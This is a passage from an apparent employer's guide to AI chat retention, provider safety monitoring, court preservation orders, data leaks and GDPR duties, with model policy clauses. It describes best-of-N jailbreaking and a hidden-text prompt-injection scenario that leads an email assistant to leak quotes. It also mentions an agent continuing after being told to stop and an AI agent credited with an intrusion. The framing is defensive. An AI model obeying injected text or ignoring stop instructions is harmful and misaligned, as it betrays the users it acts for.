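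Separating records from chats makes more sense. *AI is changing the definition of a record*, from the law firm Reed Smith, recommends that staff save final work in the company's designated record systems and that employers set shorter periods for drafts and convenience summaries. This relies on staff remembering to save their work. K&L Gates' *Preserving AI Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) notes that some tools delete data quickly or overwrite it as the user revises, so relevant information may be gone before the lawyers know about it. Keeping chats for about three months gives staff a fair chance to save what they need, whereas with a limit of a few days, people on holiday would probably lose work.

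Staff should save a record that makes sense without the chat. For the supplier's contract, that means the summary, the name of the person who checked it, the tool's name, the date and the contract version. The prompt is worth adding if it explains the result, for example if the summary leaves out renewal because the employee asked only about early termination.

When a lawsuit is likely, the duty to preserve evidence can override all these periods, and Kilpatrick's *Discoverability of Generative AI Prompts and Outputs* warns that short defaults may conflict with that duty. The policy should therefore name someone who can stop deletion quickly.

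### A model clause on storage and retention

The clause works only with a business account that lets the employer limit how long chats are kept. Without that setting, the company would have to ask staff to delete old chats on a fixed date, such as the first working day of each quarter.

> The approved list shows where each provider stores company data, how long it keeps chats, files and logs, and when each period starts. The AI lead must check these entries against the contract and the provider's current documentation twice a year. Chats are deleted automatically after 90 days unless the list gives another period. Staff who rely on an output for a decision or a document must save it in the relevant company file within 30 days, with the prompt if it is needed to understand the output. Staff who delete a chat must also delete any file they saved from it. Archiving a chat or disconnecting a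 service does not count as deletion. Developers must ask the AI lead before using any API feature that stores data, even under a zero data retention agreement, and must set an expiry date for uploaded files. Logs kept by the company's own software follow the company's retention schedule. If the legal team tells staff to keep material, the AI lead must suspend automatic deletion the same day.

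## When safety monitoring or a court overrides deletion

A court or the provider itself can override the provider's standard retention period. In 2025 a New York court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that its users had deleted. In 2026 Anthropic required 30-day retention for its most capable models, even for customers with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement. Either change could have made an employer's policy inaccurate if it repeated the provider's earlier promise.

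### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of approved partners. They share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company would keep both models' prompts and outputs for 30 days on every platform that offered the models.

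Most employers would have noticed no difference, because Anthropic already stored chats from personal accounts and from the ordinary chat windows of its business plans. The rule affected organisations that had ZDR for the API or Claude Code, or that used Claude with ZDR through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. They could keep ZDR for older models but had to turn on retention to use the new ones.

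Anthropic does not offer ZDR in any workspace (a section of a company's API account) where users can reach one of these models. If a programmer turns on retention to try Fable on a harmless task, colleagues whose software sends client files to an older model from the same workspace also lose ZDR. Other workspaces are unaffected. On Microsoft's cloud, the retention setting covers a whole Azure subscription. The safe approach is therefore to give the new model its own workspace or subscription.

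### Why Anthropic wanted the data

Some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker can reword a forbidden request hundreds of times until one version gets through, a technique known as best-of-N jailbreaking. A filter that checks each request and then discards it can't detect this pattern, or a spying or extortion campaign split into harmless-looking tasks.

Monitoring can also protect the customer. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen business credentials, which it finds hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. AI agents can also go wrong over a long task without anyone intending harm. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of a system that carries on after the user has told it to stop.

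No system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time, as Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report. But that doesn't mean the provider has to hold the information, or that a month is the right length of time to keep it. Anthropic already had a thirty-day limit for ordinary API data, so that period may simply have been convenient.

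### Why customers objected

Many companies had bought ZDR because they had a duty to keep other people's information confidential. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, unpublished financial information and drug-safety reports. A customer might break those rules if a reviewer at Anthropic opened a flagged prompt. Storing data with another outside company also meant notifying clients and updating contracts.

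Anthropic's June rule allowed only a small group of approved employees to open a conversation, and only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer had asked them to in writing. They had to use software that prevented copying and downloading, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access.

Another version of the same Anthropic help article sets the threshold at "potential harm", without "serious", and exempts anything the automated systems flag from the 30-day deletion. The first version exempts only data that is part of a safety investigation or that the law requires Anthropic to keep, and the rules in force in late November follow that wording. A law firm defending a client accused of hacking would send plenty of text that the systems might flag. Under the looser wording, a mistaken flag alone could have let Anthropic keep that text longer.

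Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which publishes tests of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed the foundation's private questions. Microsoft reportedly withheld Fable 5 from its own staff while selling it to customers.

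According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic had predicted in its August risk report that customers used to zero retention would dislike the rule, and that it could lose business if rivals didn't adopt a similar one. OpenAI decided against such a rule.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. It works roughly as follows:

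1. The customer's software sends a prompt and the model answers.
2. The prompt and output go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls.
3. OpenAI's automated system reads related requests together and looks for patterns of misuse.
4. If it finds one, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity.
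5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the text.

Private Safety Processing is for eligible business and API customers. It does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI planned to start the rollout in September. By late November, OpenAI's API documentation listed it as an option for customers that set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

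### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

News that Anthropic would soften its rule leaked the day after OpenAI's post. Anthropic officially announced the change on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. It had designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) with more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest American banks. Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, told CNBC that the work took hundreds of hours, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*.

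With EFS, prompts and outputs go to the customer's own cloud account, where the customer can set access rules and hold the encryption keys. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop hacking tools or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.

Each flag is a "Safety Case" that contains no prompts or responses, as Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*. The customer's security team collects the case and looks up the underlying text in the customer's own storage. Once the text has reached that storage, Anthropic and the cloud companies keep no copy, and their staff cannot review it. On Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version, the cloud company runs the monitoring instead of Anthropic.

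Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that customers could start keeping their own prompts and responses in late November. EFS is still in public beta for eligible organisations. Anthropic has promised support for Microsoft's cloud but has not yet delivered it.

| | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) |
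| --- | --- | --- |
| Who stores the text | The customer; in another version, OpenAI | The customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses to |
| What the automated system reads | Related prompts and outputs | A rolling window of prompts and outputs |
| Who gets the signal | The customer gets the full alert, OpenAI its category and severity | The customer gets a Safety Case without the text |
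| Who pays | The customer presumably pays for its own storage | The customer pays its cloud company; Anthropic charges nothing |
| Status in late November 2026 | Available to approved API customers | Public beta |

### What the new designs leave open

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it". To find a pattern of unsafe use, the provider's software has to decrypt and read the text, wherever it is stored. A customer that holds the encryption keys can withdraw this access later, but the monitoring then stops working. When the article appeared, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had published an independent audit of its design or its exact criteria for unsafe use.

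It is also unclear how long an EFS customer must keep the text. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* reports that customers apply their own retention policies, but the DeepLearning.AI article says the 30-day requirement remains. An employer should get the answer in writing before it promises clients a deletion date.

In its September announcement, Anthropic described customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review as separate EFS options, each of which the customer has to turn on. A company could therefore move the logs to its own cloud account without ruling out human review at Anthropic. A policy that says only "we use EFS" is too vague, as is one that says only "we have ZDR".

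Both designs give the customer more work. When OpenAI's system was still a preview, Gogia argued that zero data retention moves the burden of investigation without removing it. A firm of thirty people may not have a security team to work through alerts, as a bank does, and unread alerts give no protection.

Storing the text also creates a new copy, so a company that had ZDR at the provider and no logs of its own now holds a searchable record of what its staff and software sent to the model. It has to protect that record and decide when to delete it, and it may have to hand the record over if somebody sues the company. I still expect most regulated firms to prefer this to a copy at the provider.

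### What the providers may still do

In its August post, OpenAI said its staff would not have access to customers' content under Private Safety Processing, even when the system flagged it. The API documentation also describes two arrangements that an employer could easily miss, under which OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from a specific customer for particular models after notifying that customer in writing.

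- **Private Retention.** OpenAI keeps the customer's text in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure. No person reviews them unless the law requires it. OpenAI used to call this "Eyes Off".
- **Safety Retention.** OpenAI may keep text that its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its rules, and its staff may read it. OpenAI can impose this only if it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

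Safety Retention is narrower than Anthropic's June rule because it applies to named customers and flagged text, and most companies will probably never receive a notice from OpenAI. But a company that does would have an outsider reading its text, which is what the banks objected to. The notice would also be easy to overlook if it went to whoever opened the account three years ago.

Such a notice could also affect where the text is stored. OpenAI accepts customers under any of these arrangements for its European region, but for the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and several other regions it lists only ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring as conditions. A British company that lost ZDR for a model might therefore also lose UK storage for it, and should ask OpenAI whether it would.

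Until EFS is fully available, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 with ZDR for their own internal applications. Anthropic calls this arrangement temporary and may change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse. Other commercial customers remain under the 30-day rule. Real-time filters check every request, whatever the storage arrangement.

### The New York Times orders

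A provider can choose its own monitoring rules but has much less choice about a court order. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, arguing that they had used its articles to build AI models without permission. ChatGPT's outputs were possible evidence because they might reproduce those articles, but OpenAI was deleting some of the outputs in the ordinary course of business.

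On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the dispute over evidence, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had erased themselves. OpenAI told customers which accounts were affected:

| Covered by the order | Not covered |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| ChatGPT Team, now called ChatGPT Business | API customers with a ZDR agreement |
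| API customers without ZDR | |

The order did not affect zero data retention (ZDR) customers because OpenAI had no stored text of theirs to preserve. ChatGPT Team should worry small employers because the order treated it like a personal account, even though it was a paid business account with a no-training promise. If an employee on that plan deleted a chat on 1 June 2025 that contained a supplier's contract, OpenAI had to keep the copy, even if the company's policy said it would be gone by 1 July.

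The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI went back to its normal deletion schedule. It still held a limited set of April–September data for the case. Data preserved under a court order may therefore be kept after the order ends.

Wang's next major order, in November 2025, required OpenAI to hand over chats, not just keep them. It covered a random sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them had nothing to do with the lawsuit and proposed searching for the relevant ones instead. Wang refused to reconsider in December, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her decision in January 2026.

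The sample came from consumer accounts, and a protective order restricts who may see it. OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations, so any particular one is very unlikely to have been included. But Samsung's engineers pasted in their code in March 2023, within the period the sample covers. If the sample had included their chats, the other side's lawyers and experts could have read the code.

These orders came from one court in one case, and another judge might not exempt Enterprise accounts. Text that the provider never stored is the safest, because a court can't order a company to preserve what it doesn't have. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced their new designs, neither addressed whether a court could reach logs on a customer's own servers in a lawsuit against the provider.

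### Naming the model in the policy

An approved list that says "Claude, company account, ZDR" would have been accurate on 8 June 2026 but misleading the next day for anyone who switched to Fable 5. To see the difference, suppose the consultancy from earlier, whose client forbids it to show plans to outsiders, uses software that sends the plans to Claude through the API on 1 December 2026, and no filter flags them.

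| Model and arrangement | Stored copy | Who could read it if a filter did flag it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older Claude model with ZDR | None | Possibly Anthropic, which may keep flagged text |
| Fable 5.2, standard terms | At Anthropic until about 31 December | Anthropic's approved reviewers |
| Fable 5.2, temporary ZDR | None | Depends on the terms Anthropic agreed |
| Fable 5.2, EFS with all three options on | In the consultancy's own cloud account | The consultancy's own staff |

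The tool and the account can look the same to staff in every row, because the only differences are a model name in a menu or a line of code and a setting that most staff never see. The policy therefore has to approve each model together with its retention arrangement, and somebody has to stop staff from choosing an unapproved model. Where the tool lets an administrator hide unapproved models, doing so is more reliable than asking staff to remember version numbers.

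Checking the list twice a year, as the storage clause requires, is too slow, because Anthropic added new models to its 30-day rule three times in five months, on 9 June, 31 August and 9 November. The AI lead should recheck the terms whenever a provider releases a model that staff might want, and before a tool changes its default. The check needn't take long, as it only has to establish whether the provider stores the text, for how long, who can read it if a filter flags it, and whether the provider can change any of this on its own.

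It also makes sense to block new models until the check is done. Programmers will dislike the wait, since they usually want a new model the day it comes out. A company can let them try it immediately with public data in a separate workspace, without affecting anyone's zero data retention (ZDR).

### A model clause on new models and legal orders

This clause adds to the clause on storage and retention. A company that has no ZDR agreement can leave out the sentence about workspaces.

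> The approved list names each tool, account type and model that staff may use. Staff must not switch to an unlisted model, even if the tool offers it. Before adding a model, the AI lead must record whether the provider keeps prompts and outputs, for how long, and who may read them if a safety system flags them. The AI lead must repeat this check whenever the provider changes its terms or a tool changes its default model, and must suspend the model if the new terms do not suit the data that staff enter. Developers must get the AI lead's written approval before turning on data retention, or adding a model that requires it, in a workspace that handles confidential or restricted information. Anyone who receives a provider's notice about retention, monitoring or a court order must forward it to the AI lead and the legal team the same day. The security team must review a provider's safety alerts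 within one working day. The deletion dates on the approved list describe the provider's normal practice, and a court order or safety investigation may extend them. Staff must not tell a client that a provider has deleted the client's information unless the legal team has confirmed it.

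## How stored data is protected and how it has leaked

Once a provider holds a copy of the data, its security determines who else can get access to it. Providers advertise similar protections, and OpenAI's list for business customers is typical. Each protection stops some threats but not others, and several leaks have happened while the protections were working as designed.

### Encryption in transit and at rest

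Encryption scrambles text so that only someone with the right key can read it. OpenAI encrypts business data while it travels between the customer and OpenAI, and while it is stored on disk.

Encryption in transit stops other people on a café's wifi from reading a supplier's contract that an employee pastes into ChatGPT. The protection ends at the server that decrypts the text, which may not belong to OpenAI. When a customer has its API requests processed in the United States or Europe, OpenAI uses a service from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, to decrypt them in that region.

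Encryption at rest protects against someone who steals a disk or copies the raw storage files. It doesn't stop the provider's own systems from reading the text, because those systems can use the key, and a model can't summarise a contract that is still encrypted. If the employee reopens the chat the next day to ask about the notice period, OpenAI's servers decrypt the contract, feed it to the model with her new question, and encrypt the longer conversation before storing it again. Misuse filters and human reviewers also work on readable text.

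A provider that says its storage is encrypted is promising to protect chats from people who steal the stored data, not from the provider itself. An intruder who takes over a program or account that is allowed to read the chats can also read them.

### Keys the customer holds

OpenAI also offers Enterprise Key Management, which lets a customer control its own encryption keys. In such arrangements, the customer usually keeps the main key in its own cloud account, and the provider's systems need access to it whenever they decrypt something. The customer can cut off that access at any time, so after a break-in or a dispute it can make the stored copies unreadable at once, without waiting 30 days for the provider to delete them.

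Until the customer withholds the key, though, the provider can still read the text. Customer-held keys also don't protect against a thief who has logged in as an employee, or cover a copy that one of the provider's suppliers holds under a different key. A company that loses its key also loses its chats. A bank with a security team may find customer-held keys worthwhile, but most small firms would gain more from a short retention limit.

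### Sign-on, roles and logs

With single sign-on, staff log in to the AI tool through the company's login system. The company can require a second proof of identity, and it can cut off each person who leaves by closing one account. ChatGPT Business includes single sign-on, and OpenAI's larger plans can also create and remove accounts automatically. These controls don't cover personal accounts, which many staff still use for work.

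Role-based access controls what each group of staff can do inside the tool. ChatGPT Business has three roles (member, admin and owner), whereas the larger plans let a company set permissions by group for connected apps, shared projects, custom GPTs and web search. A company could there let the purchasing team, but not interns, connect the tool to its files. But roles can't stop an authorized user, such as an HR manager, from pasting in the wrong file.

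Audit logs record who did what. They do not prevent intrusions by themselves, but after an incident they may be the only way to find out which accounts an intruder used. Alerts based on logs work only if the intruder's activity looks unusual, and the activity of an intruder with a valid login may look normal.

### What certificates cover

A SOC 2 Type 2 report is an accountant's opinion on whether a company's security controls worked over a set period, often six months or a year. ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and outside bodies certify that companies follow it. OpenAI lists both, along with related ISO standards for cloud security, personal data in the cloud and privacy management.

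These documents are useful because they show that an outside auditor has checked, for example, that the provider tests software changes and removes leavers' access, though not that every change works. They also cover only a stated scope, and a SOC 2 report may leave out the controls at the provider's own suppliers. Whoever approves a tool should ask for the report itself, rather than rely on a logo on a web page, and check which products and dates it covers, any exceptions the auditor found and which suppliers it excludes.

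### Data residency

Data residency concerns where text is held and does little to prevent its theft. As the UK example showed, text stored in a region may be processed elsewhere. A British company that wants storage and processing in the same region could choose OpenAI's European region, which covers the European Economic Area and Switzerland, though whether that suits it depends partly on the law on transfers abroad.

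The promise is also narrower for ChatGPT than for the API. Eligible ChatGPT customers can choose to have the model generate its answers in the United States or Europe. API customers can also choose a region for the rest of the processing, which suggests that some of this processing may take place outside the chosen region for ChatGPT.

OpenAI's API documentation contains several conditions that a company could easily miss:

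- A customer sets the region when it creates a project, so its older projects don't move.
- Programmers can instead choose a region for each request, by sending it to a regional web address. If they forget the address on one request from an ordinary project, nothing limits where OpenAI processes it.
- Besides account data and usage statistics, the commitment excludes the template that tells the model which fields to fill in, so a programmer who names a field "offer price for" followed by the target company has put a secret outside the region.
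- Every region except the United States requires OpenAI's approval for zero data retention or a similar control, plus a signed amendment to the contract. The United Arab Emirates needs a further approval.
- Regional service costs 10% more for eligible models released since 5 March 2026.

A small firm that doesn't qualify should leave regions out of its policy.

### Bugs that exposed chats

On 20 March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of strangers' chats in their own history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the leak to the shared connections that ChatGPT's servers used to reach a fast temporary store of user information. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and whoever used that connection next could receive it. Usually the mismatch caused an error, but sometimes the leftover data looked like what the next request was expecting.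 A change OpenAI made to its servers at 1 a.m. Pacific time that day had caused a surge of cancelled requests.

Some users may also have seen the first message of a stranger's new conversation. The bug may have exposed payment details, including the last four digits of a card, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. OpenAI believes very few people saw these details. Encryption and passwords did not prevent the leak, because OpenAI's own servers sent the data to users who had logged in properly.

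The same kind of fault can occur between companies. BeyondMachines' *Asana reports logic flaw in AI Integration feature exposing customer data* describes a fault in an experimental feature that connected AI tools to Asana, a project management service. The fault may have let one organisation's users see another's data.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI fixed a ChatGPT flaw that could have exposed users' private chats. According to InternetUA's *ChatGPT міг злити приватні чати через одне посилання* (2026), a Ukrainian report, an attacker could hide a script in a public ChatGPT conversation and send the victim the link. If the victim opened it while logged in, the script would run and could copy all their private chats to another server. Researchers at a firm called Parameter Labs reported the flaw on 18 October and tested it only on their own accounts. No victims have come to light, but someone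 else could have used the flaw before it was fixed. The researchers advise opening links from strangers in a private browser window without logging in.

### Shared chats in search engines

In 2025 search engines listed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) describes medical questions, business details and at least one password among them. The users had clicked "share", perhaps to send a conversation to a colleague or to their own email address. Grok created a web page for each shared chat that search engines could index, without warning the users.

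ChatGPT had a similar feature that year, but users had to create a link and then tick a box labelled "Make this chat discoverable" (Constantinescu, 2025, *OpenAI Pulls 'Make Chat Discoverable' Feature from ChatGPT to Safeguard Privacy*). Google listed just over 4,500 of those chats before OpenAI withdrew the feature, and the thousands of people who ticked the box may not have understood what it meant. ChatGPT had far more users than Grok, so the extra click probably prevented a lot of exposure, although OpenAI's experiment was also brief.

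Neither case involved an attacker. An employee who wants to show a colleague a chat should use a link that works only inside the company's workspace, or copy the useful part into a company document.

### Suppliers of the supplier

A provider passes data to other companies that an employer may never have heard of. Mixpanel, a web analytics company, worked for OpenAI until November 2025. An attacker got into Mixpanel's systems and copied a dataset about users of OpenAI's API website. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, rough locations and account identifiers, and says that no chats or passwords leaked. Three weeks later OpenAI added that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users who had sent support requests.

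The danger was that the thief could send convincing fake emails, knowing who used OpenAI's API and for which organisation. The data residency promise also does not cover this kind of data. Mixpanel learned of the break-in on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, so for about two weeks OpenAI could not have told customers exactly who was affected.

Fireworks AI, an American company that runs AI models for other businesses, discovered a break-in on 6 October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that on 24 October attackers reached the company's development machines through a cloud company that hosted them. Three Fireworks customers then traced incidents of their own to Fireworks.

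One was Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents. The stolen data included transcripts of chats with its assistant, Notion AI, from fewer than 1% of customer workspaces. These too were extra copies made for monitoring. Notion had kept them for Insights, a feature that shows managers how their teams use AI, and used Fireworks to sort them.

Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that, for the vast majority of affected workspaces, the chats carried no label identifying their author or company. The chats still contained any names people had typed into them.

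Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep no data. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Notion's finding that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Fireworks says that its main services keep no data by default and were not affected. Both could be true if Notion's sorting jobs ran on stored files, but nobody has confirmed that they did. *Fireworks’ Enterprise ZDR Setting Leaves Existing Batch Files in Place* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company's account-wide zero-retention setting is off by default, and that switching it on doesn't erase batch files a customer uploaded earlier.

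The timing matters to anyone who had pasted in a password:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 24 October | Attackers reach Fireworks' development machines |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that attackers accessed a small dataset, which contains only test data |
| 3–4 November | Notion disconnects from Fireworks and deletes its data there |
| 6 November | Fireworks warns that customer data may be involved |
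| 8 November | Fireworks confirms which data |
| 9 November | Notion contacts affected customers |

At least sixteen days passed between the theft and the warning, and the deletion on 4 November came too late to help. Notion advised affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had entered. Cornelißen adds, citing comments on the forum Hacker News, that Notion did not notify individual users automatically, so the workspace owner had to tell them.

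One such stolen key, which the code editor Cursor had given Fireworks, opened a store of records of what Cursor's coding assistants had done. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the records contained working credentials, which led to a tampered copy of an extension for Claude Code on Cursor's servers. The third customer, Uber, lost drivers' licence data. The attacker used credentials that Uber had issued to Fireworks, so Uber's alerts never went off.

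**302.ai** resells access to many AI models through one service. In October 2026, researchers at the news site Cybernews found that it had left a storage area on Microsoft's cloud open to the internet. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports 17.6 million exposed files, including more than 144,000 chat logs with personal information. Fadilpašić's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (2026) gives a slightly higher total in its headline. Nobody has confirmed that a criminal found the files before the researchers did. The files were probably encrypted at rest, since Microsoft encrypts stored files by default. But the storage service decrypts a file for anyone with permission to open it, and 302.ai's settings gave that permission to everyone.

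Two other incidents in 2026 seem not to have exposed chats. Attackers who tampered with TanStack, a set of free software components, gained access to the keys that prove an app comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no malicious software signed with those keys, but users of its Mac apps had to update. In July, an intruder gained access to internal datasets and credentials at the AI platform Hugging Face, whose *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent.

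### Stolen accounts

Criminals can log in as an OpenAI customer without breaking into OpenAI itself. They mostly do this with infostealers, malicious programs that copy saved passwords, session tokens and other secrets from an infected computer. Session tokens are small files that keep a user logged in. A thief with a working token may not need the password or the second proof of identity, and changing the password doesn't always end the session.

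SOCRadar, a security company, found over 80,000 company domains in more than a million infostealer records linked to AI services. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой*, a Russian report on the study, stresses that these are not 80,000 confirmed breaches. SOCRadar looked more closely at 482 large companies and found 5,434 records tied to about 1,500 work email addresses, or roughly three people per company. That is few for a large employer, but one person's chat history can hold years of code and contracts. OpenAI accounts made up about 90% of the records, which SOCRadar attributes to ChatGPT's popularity and to accounts that staff opened without approval.

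Claude users also had sessions stolen in August 2026. Anthropic ended the stolen sessions, removed saved payment details and refunded charges it judged unauthorised. It attributed the thefts to infostealers on the users' own computers, not to a flaw in Claude.

Single sign-on helps here if the company also sets sessions to expire quickly, because a stolen token then stops working sooner. A 90-day retention limit also helps, because a thief who opens the account finds only three months of chats instead of possibly everything since 2023. An infected computer needs cleaning before anyone types a new password into it.

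### Tools that obey the wrong text

When a chatbot is connected to email or files, its model receives the employee's request and the documents it fetches as one run of text. The model can't reliably distinguish instructions from material it should only read, and passwords don't address this problem.

Prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an AI tool will read, is one cause of the agent leaks that Mireshghallah and Li describe. Suppose a purchasing manager asks an AI assistant with access to her mailbox to summarise the week's messages from suppliers. One supplier has added an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI assistant to find competitors' latest quotes and send them to a certain address. The manager can't see the instruction, but if the assistant follows it, the quotes are sent from her own account, with her permissions, and the log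 records an email sent by her assistant.

Providers train their models to ignore such lines, but can't guarantee that they will. The attack fails if the tool can't reach anything private, reads nothing written by outsiders, or has no way to send anything out. The last is usually the easiest to arrange, by requiring a person to approve each message. The approval rule has to cover more than email, since a tool can also leak data by opening a web address that contains it. Approval works less well once staff are clicking "yes" forty times a day, so it is better to keep a tool that reads outsiders' messages away from the most sensitive files.

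Connecting a model to company files can also leak data within the company. CrowdStrike's *Data Leakage* warns that permissions on individual documents can get lost in the process. A salesperson who asks about a colleague's availability might then receive a line from a disciplinary file. CrowdStrike sells security software and so has an interest in the warning, but an employer can test the claim for free by logging in as a junior employee and asking the tool about salaries.

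Finally, a breach of a connected service can expose a company's data. Drift, a chat tool for sales teams, was breached in August 2025. The software company Elastic (2025) found that Drift's connection to Elastic's email had exposed one account.

### Matching threats to protections

In the table, "less data" means putting less into the tool and keeping it for less time. The last column marks the threats that an employer can counter only in this way.

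| Threat | What helps | Only less data would meet it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone intercepts a prompt on the network | Encryption in transit | |
| A thief takes a disk or raw storage files | Encryption at rest | |
| A stranger has a staff password | Single sign-on with a second proof of identity | |
| Malware steals an open session | Clean computers and short sessions | |
| A leaver can still log in | Single sign-on, automatic removal of accounts | |
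| A colleague opens something private | Role-based access, checked against audit logs | |
| An employee publishes a chat by link | Switching off public links | |
| An email or document misleads a connected tool | Narrow connections, approval before anything goes out | |
| The provider's systems or reviewers read stored text | Contract terms; customer-held keys, once withdrawn | Yes |
| A bug shows a chat to another customer | Nothing the employer controls | Yes |
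| A supplier keeps text it promised to discard | Nothing the employer controls | Yes |
| A court makes the provider hand over chats | Nothing the employer controls | Yes |

Certificates don't appear because they are evidence about the other protections, and data residency doesn't because a thief can copy data from any region.

### A model clause on security and incidents

This clause assumes a business account with single sign-on. A company whose plan lacks one of the controls should leave out the sentence that depends on it.

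> Staff must log in to AI tools through the company's single sign-on and only on company-managed devices. They must not create public links to chats, and may share chats only inside the company workspace. They must open shared chats from outsiders in a private browser window without logging in. When a tool is connected to email, files or another service, the AI lead must limit its access to the data the task needs and test the connection from a junior account before staff use it. A connected tool must not send, publish or delete anything until an employee has read and approved it. The IT team must remove a leaver's access on the day they leave. For each tool, the AI lead must record where the provider processes company data, which other companies receive prompts, and the date of the latest independent security report. Anyone who receives a security notice from a provider, or suspects malware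 on their device, must tell the AI lead and the IT team the same day. The IT team must then end all open sessions on the affected accounts and replace any password or key that appears in the chats. The AI lead must tell the staff whose chats are affected, even if the provider has notified only the account owner.

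## What data-protection law requires of the employer

An employer stays responsible for personal data after it reaches an AI provider, and usually after it reaches the provider's suppliers. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, is the best place to start, partly because it also applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor what they do there. The UK kept a very similar law after leaving the EU.

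The GDPR covers only personal data. A European manufacturer that lost code like Samsung's would not have breached it, but all the duties below would apply to a meeting transcript like Samsung's. Fines for breaking the basic principles or the rules on sending data abroad can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For failures over contracts, security and breach notices, the limit is €10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher.

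### Controller and processor

A controller decides why and how personal data is used, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a guest writes to a hotel to complain, the hotel is the controller of the personal data in her letter. If the manager summarises the letter with an AI tool, using a business account that comes with a data processing agreement, the provider is the hotel's processor and may use the letter only as the hotel instructs. The hotel's legal basis for handling the complaint generally covers the provider's work too, as it covers the company that runs the hotel's email.

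If the manager uses a personal account, the provider decides how long to keep the chat and whether to train on it, under its contract with the manager. The provider is then a separate controller, and the manager has disclosed a guest's letter to an outsider. That disclosure needs its own legal basis, which the hotel will struggle to find. The hotel also cannot easily blame the manager, who was doing the hotel's work.

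Under Article 28, a processor that decides for itself what to use the data for counts as a controller for that use. An administrator who opts in to training, or a lawyer who sends a conversation as feedback, may therefore be disclosing data to a new controller without noticing. Whoever approves a tool should ask which uses the provider reserves for itself, such as safety monitoring or usage statistics.

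### The duties, article by article

| GDPR article | What the employer must do | What the policy must state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | Use data for set purposes, only as much as they need and only for as long | The permitted tasks, how much staff may enter, and when each copy goes |
| 6 | Have a legal basis | The basis for each approved use |
| 9 | Keep out health and other special data unless an exception applies | The exception, or a ban |
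| 13 and 14 | Tell people who receives their data | Who updates the privacy notices when the tools change |
| 28 | Have a contract with each processor | That staff use only tools with a signed agreement, and who may sign |
| 32 | Protect data in proportion to the risk | Logins, devices and access |
| 33 | Report breaches | Whom staff must tell, and how fast |
| 35 | Assess high-risk uses before they start | Who decides whether a use needs an assessment |
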